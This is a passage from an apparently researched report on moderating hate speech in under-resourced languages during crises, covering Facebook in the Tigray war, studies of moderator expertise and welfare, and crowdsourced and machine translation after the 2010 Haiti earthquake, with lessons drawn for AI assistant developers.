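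After Haugen testified, Facebook said that she had worked there for less than two years and had never attended a decision meeting with top executives, WTOP (2021) reported. This is a reason for caution about her account of executives' motives, but it matters less for language coverage, because reporters read the documents themselves. Iyengar found in *Facebook has language blind spots around the world* that the company's own researchers had repeatedly warned about gaps in that coverage.

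Facebook had to decide to add a language, but an AI assistant can write Tigrinya on the day of its release because its model learned the language from training text. A developer can therefore gain users in a language that none of its reviewers read, without anyone having chosen to support it.

### Twenty-five reviewers in Nairobi

The outsourcing company Sama had reviewers in Nairobi who checked Facebook posts from much of Africa. Foxglove's *2nd Petitioners Supporting Affidavit* (2022), filed in a lawsuit over the war, lists ten languages they handled, including Amharic, Tigrinya, Oromo and Somali. According to Amnesty International, about 25 of Sama's reviewers dealt with Ethiopia, a country of 117 million people. Meta says that less than 10% of the population used Facebook. If the figure was 5%, there were 234,000 users per reviewer, compared with 202,000 in Myanmar at the end of 2018.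 Facebook may have had other reviewers for Ethiopia elsewhere.

Former reviewers said managers pressed them to decide each item in 50 to 55 seconds. Sama denies setting any limit on handling time.

The gradual change in words for Tigrayans during the war may have done more damage. Abiy called the TPLF's leaders a "junta" and "daytime hyenas", and other people then applied both terms to Tigrayans in general. A former reviewer whom Amnesty International calls Taye said that when his team spotted a new term, they told a quality analyst, who told a specialist in Ireland, and the answer could take months. Any developer of a social network or an AI assistant could cause the same delay by separating the people who read the language from the people who can change the rules.

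The post that the Amharic classifier flagged in July 2021 shows that reading the language does not settle every case either. Its author claimed that TPLF forces had killed and raped civilians in Raya Kobo, a town in the Amhara region, with help from Tigrayan residents, and ended with a promise to win freedom through struggle. Nobody involved could quickly establish whether the accusation was true. About 5,000 people saw the post. An Amharic-speaking reviewer removed it as hate speech, and a second upheld the removal on appeal. Meta then decided that both had been wrong and restored it, but in December the Oversight Board ruled that it broke Meta's rules on incitement.

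### What the removal figures leave out

Between March 2020 and March 2021, Facebook removed 87,000 pieces of hate speech in Ethiopia and found 89% of them before any user reported them. Ndegwa and Smith wrote that from May to October 2021 the company acted on more than 92,000 pieces and found about 98% of them before users did. The monthly total roughly doubled, from about 7,000 to 15,000, although the later figure also includes Instagram and may count actions other than removal.

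As in Myanmar, these percentages do not measure recall. Facebook's worldwide figure at the time was 97%, but in UK Parliament's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), Haugen told British legislators that internal estimates she had seen put the share of hate speech Facebook removed at 3% to 5%. If that rate had held in Ethiopia, the 92,000 pieces would have come from a total between 1.8 and 3.1 million. Nobody has published a rate for Ethiopia, and it could have been lower because the classifiers were newer and weaker.

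The two percentages imply that reports from users and partner organisations led to about 800 removals a month in the first period and about 300 in the second, while the war was getting worse. The classifiers may have been reaching the posts first, or users may have given up reporting. A leaked report from 2021 supports the second explanation, since it found that Ethiopians were less likely to complete a report than users in any other at-risk country. The company blamed poor digital literacy, but its reporting screens were also confusing and lacked local languages, according to the press account that Amnesty International cites.

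### The killing of Meareg Amare

Meareg Amare was a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University in the Amhara region. An anonymous Facebook page called "BDU Staff", with more than 50,000 followers, named him as an enemy. The dates below come from Amnesty International's report and an account by his son, Abrham Meareg, that Amnesty published separately.

| Date | Event | Days since the first post |
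|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2021 | The page posts his photograph, says he is hiding at the university and accuses him of abuses | 0 |
| 10 October | A second post names his neighbourhood and accuses him of theft and of helping in massacres | 1 |
| 14 October | Abrham begins reporting the posts, and does so repeatedly | 5 |
| 3 November | Gunmen follow Meareg home from the university and shoot him | 25 |
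| 9 November | Meta publishes its account of its safety work in Ethiopia | 31 |
| 11 November | Facebook tells Abrham that the posts broke its rules and that it has removed them | 33 |

Some commenters on the posts asked why anyone was wasting time writing on Facebook instead of going to the professor's house. Abrham said he knew at once that the posts were "a death sentence". Meareg lay in the street for seven hours, and the gunmen threatened anyone who tried to help him.

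Facebook had both reviewers and a classifier for Amharic, the language spoken in Bahir Dar and the Ethiopian language it supported best, so missing language technology does not explain this failure. The posts attacked a named person, and his son reported them 20 days before the killing. Partner organisations in Ethiopia also raised the posts with Meta that October, through a special channel and in two video meetings, but the company agreed only to monitor them. One partner recalled hearing from Meta, "We are not arbiters of the truth." The partners gave this account to Business Insider anonymously, and Meta has not published its own record of the meetings.

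The remark suggests that staff treated the posts as claims of uncertain truth. Whether the accusations were true hardly mattered for Meareg's safety, because the posts identified him to a hostile public and showed where to find him. Six days after his death, Ndegwa and Smith announced that Meta had temporarily begun removing claims that individuals in Ethiopia were spies, traitors or informants, a rule that reviewers could apply without checking whether the accusations were true.

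The evidence that the posts contributed to the killing is second-hand, but it is stronger than the evidence for any incident in the Myanmar reports. Neighbours told Abrham, who was not there, that the gunmen kept referring to the Facebook post as they drove off people trying to give first aid. He says the Ethiopian Human Rights Commission's local office corroborated the eyewitness accounts. But gunmen might have come for Meareg even without the posts, because he was a well-known Tigrayan in a region at war with Tigray, and the region's security forces were detaining people for their ethnicity. Abrham says one of the posts was still circulating in December 2022.

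### Fifteen interviews and the leaked documents

Amnesty International conducted its study from February to July 2023. Its researchers interviewed six people harmed by Facebook posts and nine others, including journalists, digital rights experts and reviewers. They read the publicly available Facebook Papers and checked the interviews against news coverage and with local organisations. Amnesty concluded that Meta had contributed to human rights abuses against Tigrayans, and called on it to pay reparations and change how it ranks posts.

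The study's other cases show failures that Meareg's does not. In December 2020, several Facebook pages accused Itsay Assefa, a Tigrayan businessman in the Oromia region, of supporting an armed group. One page listed him with eight other people and asked readers to pass the names to the intelligence service. Militiamen killed him and his son in late 2022, repeating the accusations as they did so, according to his daughter. He had known about the posts but did not take them seriously, and his family learned of them only after his death. A list of names framed as a public warning contains few of the words that hate-speech classifiers are trained to detect.

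Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty researcher who documented abuses by several sides, was able to report the posts calling for people to hunt him down. He said he got either no answer or, after a long wait, a message that the posts broke no rules.

Fifteen interviews can show how reports went astray, but not how often they did. Amnesty discloses that it chose the cases because they illustrated harm, and that it has a stake in the outcome because two of the six people are suing Meta, one of them works for Amnesty, and Amnesty has joined the case as an interested party. Meta wrote in September 2023 that it had simplified its reporting tools in Ethiopia, invested more in detection and hired more Ethiopians. In October it said that it fundamentally disagreed with the findings and could not say more because of the lawsuit.

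Of Amnesty's arguments, the one about ranking has the weakest evidence. From 2018 Facebook ordered posts partly by a score called "meaningful social interactions", which rewarded comments and replies. Some employees warned that this promoted divisive material. Amnesty infers that it also spread hatred of Tigrayans, which is likely, but Amnesty had no data on what Ethiopians saw. In a press release, Amnesty also said that Mark Zuckerberg appeared to have stopped protective measures in high-risk countries like Ethiopia. The full report gives a different account of the note behind this claim. Zuckerberg resisted applying certain measures broadly, and the note's author named Ethiopia as a place where Facebook would try them temporarily.

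Haugen favours measures that do not depend on reading a post. She told senators, in the hearing transcribed in Rev's *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies*, that systems for sorting good ideas from bad ones fail in a country with many languages, so a company should slow sharing for everybody. Meta limited the spread of posts in Ethiopia that had passed through a chain of two or more people, which it could do in all of the country's languages. An assistant has no sharing chain to limit, so the nearest equivalent would be to watch for behaviour that looks the same in any language, such as one account requesting hundreds of versions of the same leaflet.

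### Fourteen advertisements

In 2022 Global Witness, working with Foxglove and the researcher Dagim Afework Mekonnen, tested whether Facebook would detect Amharic hate speech. *Now is the time to kill* describes how the team collected 12 of the worst examples that people had posted on the platform. Four attacked the Amhara, four the Oromo and four Tigrayans. They included direct calls to kill or starve people, and none relied on coded language. The team submitted each one as an advertisement, with the text on a plain background, and scheduled them for a future date so that it could delete them before anyone saw them.

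Facebook approved all 12 examples. Global Witness told Meta, which agreed that they broke its rules. A week later, Global Witness submitted two more Amharic examples, and Facebook approved both within hours. Facebook had failed a similar test with hate speech in Myanmar that March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022).

Facebook approved all 14 advertisements, a small but informative sample. If its review had caught one such advertisement in five, it would have passed 14 in a row only about 4% of the time. Facebook had already received reports of all of the first 12 texts and removed seven of them, so it should have been able to recognise those seven.

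Global Witness's test does not establish its claim that ordinary posts must fare even worse than advertisements. The claim rests on Facebook's statement that it holds advertisements to a stricter standard, but the two may pass through different systems, and software has to extract the words from an image before it can classify them, which is harder in the Ethiopic script. Meta also said it can review advertisements again once they are running. The team submitted no harmless advertisements, so the test cannot measure the false-positive rate.

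The method applies to AI assistants better than most of the evidence from Ethiopia does. A developer with a few dozen harmful requests in a language, and a few dozen harmless ones on the same subjects, can run them through its assistant and classifiers within an hour.

### What had changed since Myanmar

By 2020 Facebook was ranking countries by risk. It had a team for places prone to conflict, a review centre in Africa and a rule against false news that could lead to violence, none of which had existed when the Mandalay rumour spread in 2014. By mid-2021 it had reviewers for four of Ethiopia's languages, whereas in Myanmar it had started with one man in Dublin. But several problems from Myanmar recurred. When the war began, Facebook had no classifier for Ethiopia's main languages, and its software could not read the local script. The reporting tool confused people, and local organisations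 found dangerous posts before Facebook did. These organisations now had an official channel for reporting posts, but the staff who received the reports could still decide to do nothing. Risk ranking helped Facebook identify where to prepare, but it did not ensure that anyone finished the preparations or acted on reports in time.

### The lawsuit and a new warning

In December 2022 Abrham Meareg, Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan civil society organisation, sued Meta in Kenya, where reviewers handled the Ethiopian posts. They asked the High Court to order Meta to stop recommending violent posts, hire more reviewers in Nairobi and create compensation funds worth about $1.8 billion. According to WNYC Studios' *Is Facebook Responsible in Ethiopia?*, Meta said it employed staff with local knowledge and was still improving detection in Ethiopia's most widely spoken languages. In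 April 2025 the High Court ruled that it had jurisdiction, without deciding whether Meta was liable. A trial might establish who read Abrham's reports and when, which Amnesty's study could not.

That same month, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) warned in *Social Media Platforms Are Spreading Violent Warmongering Content* that posts were preparing the ground for another war, this time between Ethiopia and Eritrea. The institute has studied posts about the Tigray war and interviewed reviewers. On Facebook, TikTok, X and YouTube, its researchers saw supporters and opponents of both governments threatening to destroy each other, recruiting fighters and calling for the annexation of Eritrean territory. They saw no sign that the companies were acting.

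The warning gives no count of posts or removals, so it cannot show whether monitoring had improved since 2021. It is also not fully independent of Amnesty's study, because the institute's founder, Timnit Gebru, was one of the experts Amnesty interviewed. Its clearest example is a Facebook video with 251,000 views in which a supporter of Eritrea's government threatened to "turn Tigray into dust". Other software would have had to transcribe the man's speech, in whatever language he was speaking, before a text classifier could judge the threat.

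## Studies of what reviewers need to know

Facebook responded to criticism in both Myanmar and Ethiopia by hiring native speakers. In *The Role of Expertise in Effectively Moderating Harmful Social Media Content* (2025), researchers at the DAIR institute and several universities examined whether speaking the language is enough, in which case companies could wait until a crisis to recruit reviewers. The researchers found that even fluent people who knew the Tigray war well often disagreed about which posts were harmful.

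### Seven experts and 340 posts

Researchers used keyword searches to collect 5.5 million posts about the Tigray war from X, then called Twitter. Seven journalists, activists and former moderators, fluent in Amharic, Tigrinya, Arabic and English, labelled a random selection over four months. They first spent three weeks learning a rulebook that the researchers had adapted from X's policies. Each then labelled 55 posts a week, few enough to keep the work under an hour and limit distress, according to Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray*. The group labelled 340 posts in total and met five times to discuss disagreements, according to allAfrica's *Social Media Platforms 'Failed to Adequately Moderate Genocidal Content' During Tigray War*.

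The experts disagreed on 71% of posts at first and on 40% after the five meetings. The researchers also worked out which label each post would have received by majority vote, the usual method in commercial moderation. Of those labels, 51% differed from the ones the group reached by discussion.

The 71% may overstate how often the experts disagreed about removal. They sorted posts into categories such as "violent event denial", so two of them could agree that a post was harmful and still choose different labels. The 51% shows that the method matters, but not that discussion gives the right answer, because the study had no independent answer to check against. Sometimes one expert persuaded all the others, which may have been due to that expert's knowledge or just their confidence. The study also had no comparison group of ordinary speakers, so a company cannot learn from it how much worse a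 newly hired speaker would do.

The study shows what the experts knew that a fluent speaker might not. The Tigrinya word *woyane* means "revolutionary" to Tigrayans, while Eritreans use it for the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF). During the war, the Ethiopian government and its allies used the Amharic equivalent to imply that all Tigrayans belonged to the TPLF. *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions* (Ali, 2026), by the study's lead author, explains that the meaning affects moderation decisions because a company's rules may protect an ethnic group but not a political party. The experts learned that they understood the word differently only when they discussed why they had given a post different labels.

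Another post said "Clean the cockroaches" in Amharic. Readers could recognise it as a call to kill Tigrayans only if they knew that the government and its allies regularly called Tigrayans cockroaches. One expert who had been in Tigray during the communications blackout missed this, while another, who lived abroad and had been archiving hateful posts, recognised it quickly. This complicates the complaint from Myanmar that reviewers abroad lose touch. Reviewers seem to need to have followed the online conversation recently, and a shutdown can leave the people closest to the fighting knowing less about it than people elsewhere.

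*Human-AI Collaboration in Conflict Analysis* (Cheboi, Hawke and colleagues, 2026) describes work with peacebuilders in Kenya and Sudan who labelled posts to train classifiers. In Sudan, an Arabic term meaning "the wonderful ones" had come to express ethnic hatred. Sudanese participants said that even a native speaker who wasn't following the conversation closely would think it neutral.

Profession also mattered in the DAIR study, where journalists were better than activists at spotting misinformation and activists were better at spotting slurs against particular communities. With seven people, each comparison depends on very few individuals, but the results suggest hiring from more than one profession.

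An AI assistant's reviewers would need the same knowledge as social media moderators but have fewer chances to pick it up, because they don't see a public stream of posts. Their employer would have to pay them to spend part of each day reading local social media. Some moderation companies instead block access to it at work. In *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a TikTok moderator said his work computer blocked YouTube and everything else except the moderation software.

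### Reviewers who cannot read the post

The DAIR researchers also interviewed 15 commercial moderators who had worked for one outsourcing company on posts from African countries. The company hired people for their language skills, resilience and knowledge of current affairs. It tested that knowledge with questions about public figures and political events, but Iyer notes that anyone could look up most of the answers online. Because the company was short of staff, moderators often had to review posts in languages or dialects they did not know.

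The moderators had little chance to use what they did know. One quality analyst, who checks moderators' decisions, said "it's not about what you know" but what is in the policy. The company penalised moderators whose accuracy scores fell below its standard twice in a row, and the researchers concluded that this discouraged knowledgeable people from voicing disagreement. A reviewer who realises that an innocent word has become a slur has a reason to keep quiet, because removing the post could count as an error.

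Software also sends posts to the wrong people. Shahid and colleagues, whose interviewees described Kenyan moderators receiving unfamiliar Swahili dialects, found several causes:

- Tools for collecting posts often labelled text as English because it was in Latin letters or mixed English with a local language, a habit called code-switching.
- Language identification software confused Tamil mixed with English with similar mixtures of Kannada or Telugu, because the three languages share many roots.
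- It also confused Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which have overlapping scripts.

Reviewers may be more likely to misjudge a code-switched post than one entirely in a language they don't know, because they may still feel able to decide when they understand only the English half.

Correctly identifying a post's language does not settle who should read it. One interviewee gave the example of *mathikkalla*, which means "I could not recognise you" in his region and "to neglect someone" in others. Another said male gig workers would rate comments such as "you are my sweetheart" as harmless, while the women on her team who had been harassed recognised them as part of a wider pattern of abuse.

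Of the 22 people interviewed, twelve were academics and only four had ever worked on safety at large companies. The interviewees' evidence about software is therefore first-hand, but their account of how companies assign posts to reviewers comes from very few people. The DAIR interviews support that account from the reviewers' side.

A cheap partial remedy would be a button in the review software that lets reviewers return a post as "not my language" without affecting their accuracy scores. The company could also count the returned posts to see how often its language identification was wrong.

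### Arabic posts that Facebook removed

Reviewers who misunderstand a language may also delete harmless posts. In May 2021, during the eleven-day war between Israel and Hamas in Gaza, many Arab users complained that Facebook was deleting posts in support of Palestinians. For *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) collected 448 deleted Arabic posts and had Arab annotators judge them again. Arabic has far more digital text than Tigrinya or Burmese, so a lack of data can't fully explain the deletions.

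Ten annotators judged each post against Facebook's rules, which the researchers had translated into Arabic. The annotators did not know that the posts came from Facebook or that the company had removed them. They found no violation in 59.4% of the 4,480 judgements. When asked for their own opinion, they would have kept the post in 71% of judgements.

| Annotators who found a violation | Posts | Share of the 448 |
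|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 236 | 53% |
| 4 to 6 | 65 | 15% |
| 7 to 10 | 147 | 33% |

The survey doesn't establish that most of Facebook's Arabic removals were mistakes. One of the researchers posted the form on his own Facebook page, which had about 10,000 followers, while activists were campaigning to give the app one-star ratings. Users chose which posts to submit, and those who thought a removal was fair had little reason to take part. Of the participants, 93% called Facebook "highly biased". About 44% of the responses came from Egypt and only 4% from Palestine. The researchers collected no posts from the Israeli side and had no annotators from outside the Arab world, so they could not tell whether the disagreement with Facebook was specific to Arabs or shared by users in general.

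The study also has no bearing on the false-positive rate, because it did not count the harmless posts that Facebook left alone.

Some of the removals were probably correct under Facebook's rules. About 41% of the posts concerned Palestinian armed groups and their leaders, and the rules banned praise for people involved in terrorism. One post was a prayer for Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas. The annotators saw ordinary decency in it, while Facebook may have seen support for terrorism. Hiring more Arabic speakers would not resolve that disagreement, because it is about what the rule should be. Other removals look like errors, including the removal of a post urging Muslims to educate women. About two-thirds of the users appealed, and only 16 succeeded.

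In Magdy and colleagues' study, at least one of the ten annotators dissented on 62% of the posts, counting only disagreement about whether a post broke any rule. Disagreement on the scale of the DAIR study's 71% therefore seems to be normal for political posts in wartime rather than specific to Tigray.

### Hiring people from a country at war

**Partisanship.** The people who can read the posts usually belong to one of the communities at war. The Sudanese participants in Cheboi and colleagues' project concluded that ideology and closeness to the fighting inevitably shape how people label posts, themselves included.

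The Arabic study gives some reason for optimism. In about 12% of judgements, annotators marked a post as a violation although they personally would have left it up. They also readily identified hate speech against Jews and Israelis, but were much less willing to condemn praise for Palestinian fighters. Partisans may therefore be able to enforce a clear rule against insults and threats, even when it protects the other side, but their judgements about their own side's fighters need a second opinion.

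The researchers had already screened these annotators by mixing in 50 posts with obvious answers and discarding the work of anyone who got fewer than 80% of them right. A company could prepare a similar test for each high-risk language, with threats against every side, and give it to applicants on the first day. The test would catch carelessness and open partisanship, but not ignorance of new slurs.

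Majority voting makes partisanship worse. The moderators in the DAIR study said that the larger ethnic group consistently won votes, whether or not it was right. Tigray has about 6% of Ethiopia's population, so if a company drew three reviewers at random from the whole country, about one panel in a hundred would have a majority from Tigray. When a reviewer from the targeted group dissents, a company would do better to discuss the post than to count votes.

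Moderators told Abdelkadir and colleagues that they feared being attacked because of their jobs, especially in regions with a lot of conflict. Moving them abroad creates other problems. Many had moved to Kenya, Ghana or Tunisia on short permits, which expired while their employers were supposed to be arranging longer ones. They then feared the police and could not visit their families. Relocation also doesn't protect relatives who stay behind, and an armed group may be able to reach them instead. A company can reduce the danger by keeping reviewers' names out of its messages to users and partners, and by not putting one identifiable person in charge of a language.

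Abdelkadir and colleagues surveyed 134 moderators in Africa, most of whom had worked for contractors of Meta or TikTok. On a standard ten-question scale of psychological distress, these moderators averaged 21.9, compared with 10.7 for a worldwide sample of moderators and 9.9 for the general population. Fifty-five percent were in moderate-to-severe or severe distress.

The researchers recruited participants through moderators' online groups, so people in distress may have been more likely to respond. Former moderators were worse off than current ones, perhaps because the work does lasting damage or because the worst affected leave first. Former moderators without another job had higher scores than those who had found one.

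The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) reported that doctors had diagnosed work-related post-traumatic stress disorder in former Facebook moderators at Sama. Fasica Gebrekidan, a former moderator, interviewed more than 15 ex-colleagues for the Data Workers' Inquiry (2024), a project in which moderators document their own working conditions. In Sudan, the peacebuilders sometimes labelled posts right after particular atrocities, and several found the work heavier than they had expected. But many found it meaningful, and some looked forward to the next batch.

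Hiring in a hurry increases the risk. Some of the African moderators had answered advertisements for "customer service" or "translation" and learned what the job was only in training, and one said that the training videos contained no violence. A translator hired in the first week of a war may see a neighbour's body on their second day of work. An employer can at least describe the work honestly, ask about past trauma and provide counsellors who do not report to management, since the moderators said that what they told counsellors in private sessions had leaked to managers.

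Limits on exposure increase the number of reviewers needed. The DAIR researchers capped the work at about an hour a week per person, so it would take about 30 people to do as much as one reviewer working six hours a day, five days a week.

**Training time.** The seven experts trained for three weeks and still disagreed on most posts at first. If Facebook had hired an Amharic speaker on the day a page first accused Meareg Amare, the professor in Bahir Dar, and trained that person for three weeks, the new reviewer would have started work four days before gunmen killed Meareg. Training can be shorter if new staff handle only one kind of decision, such as open threats, and pass everything else on.

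### Which decisions can wait for discussion

Discussion takes far more time than most review queues allow. The seven experts labelled 340 posts in four months, while one reviewer in the first section's invented example clears 360 in a day. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers deliberately kept the pace slow. But the crisis in that example already requires 189 reviewers to handle 67,900 flagged messages a day. If three people discussed each message for five minutes, the discussions alone would take about 2,800 people. Discussing only 1% of the messages would take about 28 people.

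The obvious difference between the experts and the former reviewers in Nairobi is that the experts could talk to each other after reading. Slower reading does not seem to be what helped the experts, since they had about 65 seconds per post, not much more than the 50 to 55 seconds the former reviewers described.

Cheboi and colleagues used a cheaper arrangement. At least three people labelled each post separately. The whole group then saw only the posts that somebody had marked as hateful, and discussed those with the most disagreement. Ties counted as "not hateful", which suits a researcher who wants a cautious estimate. In a crisis, the same rule would leave a death threat up if reviewers were evenly divided over it.

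A company can save more time by discussing words instead of individual posts. Once a group has decided how people are using *woyane* or "the wonderful ones", reviewers can apply the decision to thousands of messages, though the group will need to revisit it as usage shifts. AI developers can also avoid showing private conversations to more people this way, because a group can discuss a word using made-up examples.

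Delay does the most harm when a message puts a particular person in danger. The division below follows from the evidence so far, although nobody has tested it in a crisis.

| Decision | Who makes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| An open call to attack, or a message that identifies a target and says where to find them | One reviewer, with a second checking afterwards | At once |
| An unverified report of an attack or atrocity | One reviewer limits its spread, then asks a local contact | Within hours |
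| A word that may have become a slur | A small group from different communities | Within a day or two |
| Praise for one side's fighters, and appeals against removal | A mixed group | Within days |
| Changes to the general rules, and labels for training classifiers | Experts who have time to disagree | Over weeks |

Unverified reports are the hardest to judge. In its ruling on the Raya Kobo post, the Oversight Board acknowledged the risks of both removing such reports and leaving them up. One reviewer deciding alone will sometimes delete a true warning, while a panel that meets the next day may be too late to stop a false one. Limiting a post's spread is easier to undo than deleting it, so it does less harm when the reviewer is wrong.

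An AI assistant asked to write up such a report can decline to accuse named people or a particular village, while still helping the user report an attack, find a safe route or contact an aid organisation. The developer can review the case later, without having had to decide whether the accusation was true.

Newly recruited speakers, including volunteer translators, could make many of the decisions in the table's first row. Decisions about new slurs need people who were following the conversation before the violence began, and a company has to find them in advance.

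## Humanitarian surge translation: field reports and timed exercises

Like Facebook in Myanmar and Ethiopia, aid organisations often need to find people within days who can read a particular language. The best-documented case is the response to the earthquake in Haiti on 12 January 2010, partly because several participants were researchers who later wrote about it. Volunteers built a service for translating survivors' text messages in 48 hours, and Microsoft built a machine translation system for Haitian Creole in under five days. According to Frances Haugen, Facebook could take up to a year to add a language to its classifiers. Whether a monitoring team could match the speed of the Haiti response depends on how closely reviewing a message resembles translating it.

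### Text messages to 4636

The earthquake in Haiti killed as many as 200,000 people, according to VOA's *Shelved Machine Translator Gets New Life in Haiti Relief Effort*. Emergency services stopped working, but phone companies quickly restored 70% to 80% of the cell towers. People texted for help in Haitian Creole, which few people in the US military, the main responder, could read.

A small group of aid workers and technologists obtained a free number, 4636, which a partner of Haiti's largest phone network had been using for subscription alerts. Meier and Munro, in *The Unprecedented Role of SMS in Disaster Response*, describe how the group then built its translation platform. It worked in four steps:

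1. A survivor sent a text message to 4636.
2. A volunteer opened the message on a web page and translated it into English.
3. The volunteer chose a category, such as an emergency or a food shortage, and clicked the location on a map.
4. The platform sent the result to responders in Haiti.

*Crowdsourced translation for emergency response in Haiti* (Munro, 2010), by the linguist who coordinated the translators, reports a median time of under ten minutes for all four steps. More than 1,000 people joined in the first week. The volunteers, most of them Haitians living abroad, were spread over at least 49 countries.

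No volunteer knew all the slang and place names, so they asked each other in a chat room. One asked what *akwatab* meant, and others worked out that it was a tablet for purifying water. Another needed the location of Thomassin, an area that Google's map did not label, and a colleague who knew it "like my pocket" supplied the coordinates. Students in Boston who spoke no Creole also mapped some of the messages from the translations. They were about as accurate as the volunteers, but their median time was over four hours, compared with under five minutes for the volunteers, who also had to translate.

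Accounts of the message volume differ. In *How to Build and Ship an MT Engine from Scratch*, Lewis reports up to 5,000 messages an hour. That must have been a short burst, because at that rate all 80,000 messages the project received would have arrived in 16 hours. The volunteers processed more than 40,000 in the first six weeks, or about 950 a day, and could handle roughly 10,000 on their busiest days. By comparison, the stronger classifier in the first section's hypothetical crisis flags 67,900 messages a day.

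The responders said the service saved hundreds of lives and directed the first aid to tens of thousands of people. Nobody tested that estimate against places without such a service, and Munro wrote that the team had been unable to examine translation quality closely at the time. The evidence for speed is much stronger because the platform recorded when each message arrived.

After about a month, the organisers began moving the work to paid staff in the Haitian town of Mirebalais. They could do this quickly because Samasource, a non-profit that finds online work for poor people, had signed an agreement 20 minutes before the earthquake to open a centre there.

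### A translation system in 4 days, 17 hours and 30 minutes

A week after the earthquake, a Microsoft employee in the field asked the company's translation team whether it had a system for Haitian Creole. It did not, and nobody on the team knew the language. Lewis, one of its researchers, recorded how the team responded.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 19 January, 10:30 | The email arrives |
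| Wednesday afternoon | The team processes its first data |
| Thursday, 04:00 | The first training run starts |
| Thursday, 10:45 | The team finds that some of the data has misaligned sentences and the two languages reversed |
| Thursday, 14:15 | The first working system is ready |
| Friday morning | The first Creole linguists and translators join |
| Sunday 24 January, 00:05 | A test translation about the United States contains the phrase "ideal right of chickens" |
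| Sunday, 04:01 | The system goes live |

The team needed 52 hours to get a working system and another 62 to add data, test it and install it on Microsoft's servers. The chicken error came from a fault in how the software read curly quotation marks. An AI developer should expect similar faults when it connects a classifier to a live service, even if it can train the classifier in an afternoon.

Statistical translation systems learn from parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations. The most useful set, with 13,000 parallel sentences and 35,000 parallel terms, came from Carnegie Mellon University. Researchers there had collected it in the 1990s for DIPLOMAT, an Army-funded project to produce a portable translator. They spent nine months gathering speech and text from Haitians and two years translating it. The device sat on a shelf for four months before the university got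 it back. Robert Frederking, one of the project's leaders, kept the data because it was rare.

Microsoft added the Bible, official documents such as Haiti's constitution, sentence pairs from Wikipedia, and material from websites that shared glossaries. It later added messages sent to 4636, after bilingual speakers had corrected the hurried translations. The system had about 80,000 pairs of text segments when it went live.

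Haitian Creole had no firmly settled spelling, and people shortened words in text messages. The word *mwen* ("I" or "me") could appear as *m*, *'m* or *m'*, attached to a neighboring word or separate from it, so *ede mwen* ("help me") could become *edem*. With so little data, each variant might occur too few times for the system to learn it well. Lewis (2010), in *Haitian Creole*, explains that the team converted the variants to their full forms in both the training data and the messages users typed in. For translation into English, the team also removed accents, since it knew of no Creole words that this would confuse.

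The team could not do the same when translating into Creole, because users would have seen the misspellings. Monitoring software only has to read messages, so it can use the more aggressive method. Unlike converting between Zawgyi and Unicode in Myanmar, this method required someone who knew the language. The team found a fluent speaker with linguistic training within a couple of days.

**Measuring quality.** The team used BLEU, which scores a machine translation from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a human one:

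BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the machine's version that also occur in the human version, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same for runs of two, three and four words. B reduces the score when the machine's version is shorter than the human version. If the machine's version has c words and the human version has r, then B = e^(1 − r/c) when c < r, and B = 1 otherwise.

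The first working system scored 22.94 from Creole into English. A few months later the score was 29.89 into English and 18.30 into Creole, on a different test set of 550 sentences from the Carnegie Mellon data and only 36 text messages. This set measured how well the system translated text like its main training source, and was a poor measure of how well it translated messages from the field. Even if the system had translated all 36 messages perfectly, the true rate of serious errors could have been as high as 8%.

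BLEU also measures the wrong thing for safety work. Suppose a human translates a warning as "Do not go to the bridge tonight because soldiers are there." A machine translation that drops the word "not" but is otherwise identical scores 82. "Stay away from the bridge tonight, there are soldiers" scores 0, because it shares no run of four words with the human version. Researchers normally calculate BLEU over a whole test set, which softens such extremes, but a good overall score can still hide reversed meanings. A monitoring team would learn more by asking two speakers of the language whether each translated test message would lead to the wrong decision.

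Microsoft knowingly released its Haitian Creole translator with less data and testing than usual. The team wanted aid workers to have it at once and planned to improve it later (Chang, *Translator Fast-Tracks Haitian Creole*). Within a week, the team released the first update, which added more text it had translated by hand (Dendi, *Updating the Haitian Creole Translation system*).

Microsoft's system did little for the urgent messages to 4636, which people handled. Lewis, Munro and Vogel (2011), in *Crisis MT*, acknowledge that the volunteers did not use it directly, although some used a simpler dictionary program that one of them had written. In a sample of 200 requests to the system, about 5% clearly concerned the relief effort. Lori Thicke, a co-founder of the charity Translators without Borders, told VOA that machine translation gave its volunteers a first draft of documents such as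 treatment protocols. Unlike the urgent messages, this material could wait for a correction.

### The crisis MT cookbook

Haitian Creole was an easy case for machine translation because, besides the data at Carnegie Mellon, it had short words that change little with grammar. In many languages a single verb can take hundreds of forms, most of which would never appear in a small training set. Lewis and colleagues therefore proposed a "cookbook", a set of materials and software that the relief community would prepare before anyone knew which language would be needed next.

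The materials would be in English, ready for translation into the new language on the first day:

- *Where There Is No Doctor*, a medical handbook that already existed in 75 languages
- the English half of Carnegie Mellon's medical phrases
- anonymised text messages from earlier disasters
- the Red Cross's emergency phrasebook
- official crisis vocabulary, such as a list from the Canadian government
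- words that recur in Wikipedia's articles about floods, earthquakes and other disasters

The software would include a platform for distributing short translation tasks, with built-in connections to commercial translation services, and a phone app that stored the translated phrases for offline use. Operators would only have to switch on machine translation once a company released it for the language.

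Lewis and colleagues illustrated the plan with an imaginary earthquake in a country called Palladi. Volunteers start translating the cookbook on day 2, aid workers receive the first sections on day 3, and Microsoft and Google release translation systems on day 4. From then on, volunteers correct a machine draft of every text message, and the companies use the corrections as new training data. By day 10 the drafts are good enough to send straight to aid organisations, and volunteers handle only the difficult messages.

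Nobody had carried out the whole plan, and the imaginary timeline assumes that everything goes well. But volunteers had already combined human and machine translation in other responses. In a simulated earthquake in Colombia, they found that the software translated the names of neighbourhoods such as Puerta al Llano as if they were ordinary words. An English-speaking reviewer reading a threat translated this way might not realise that it named a place.

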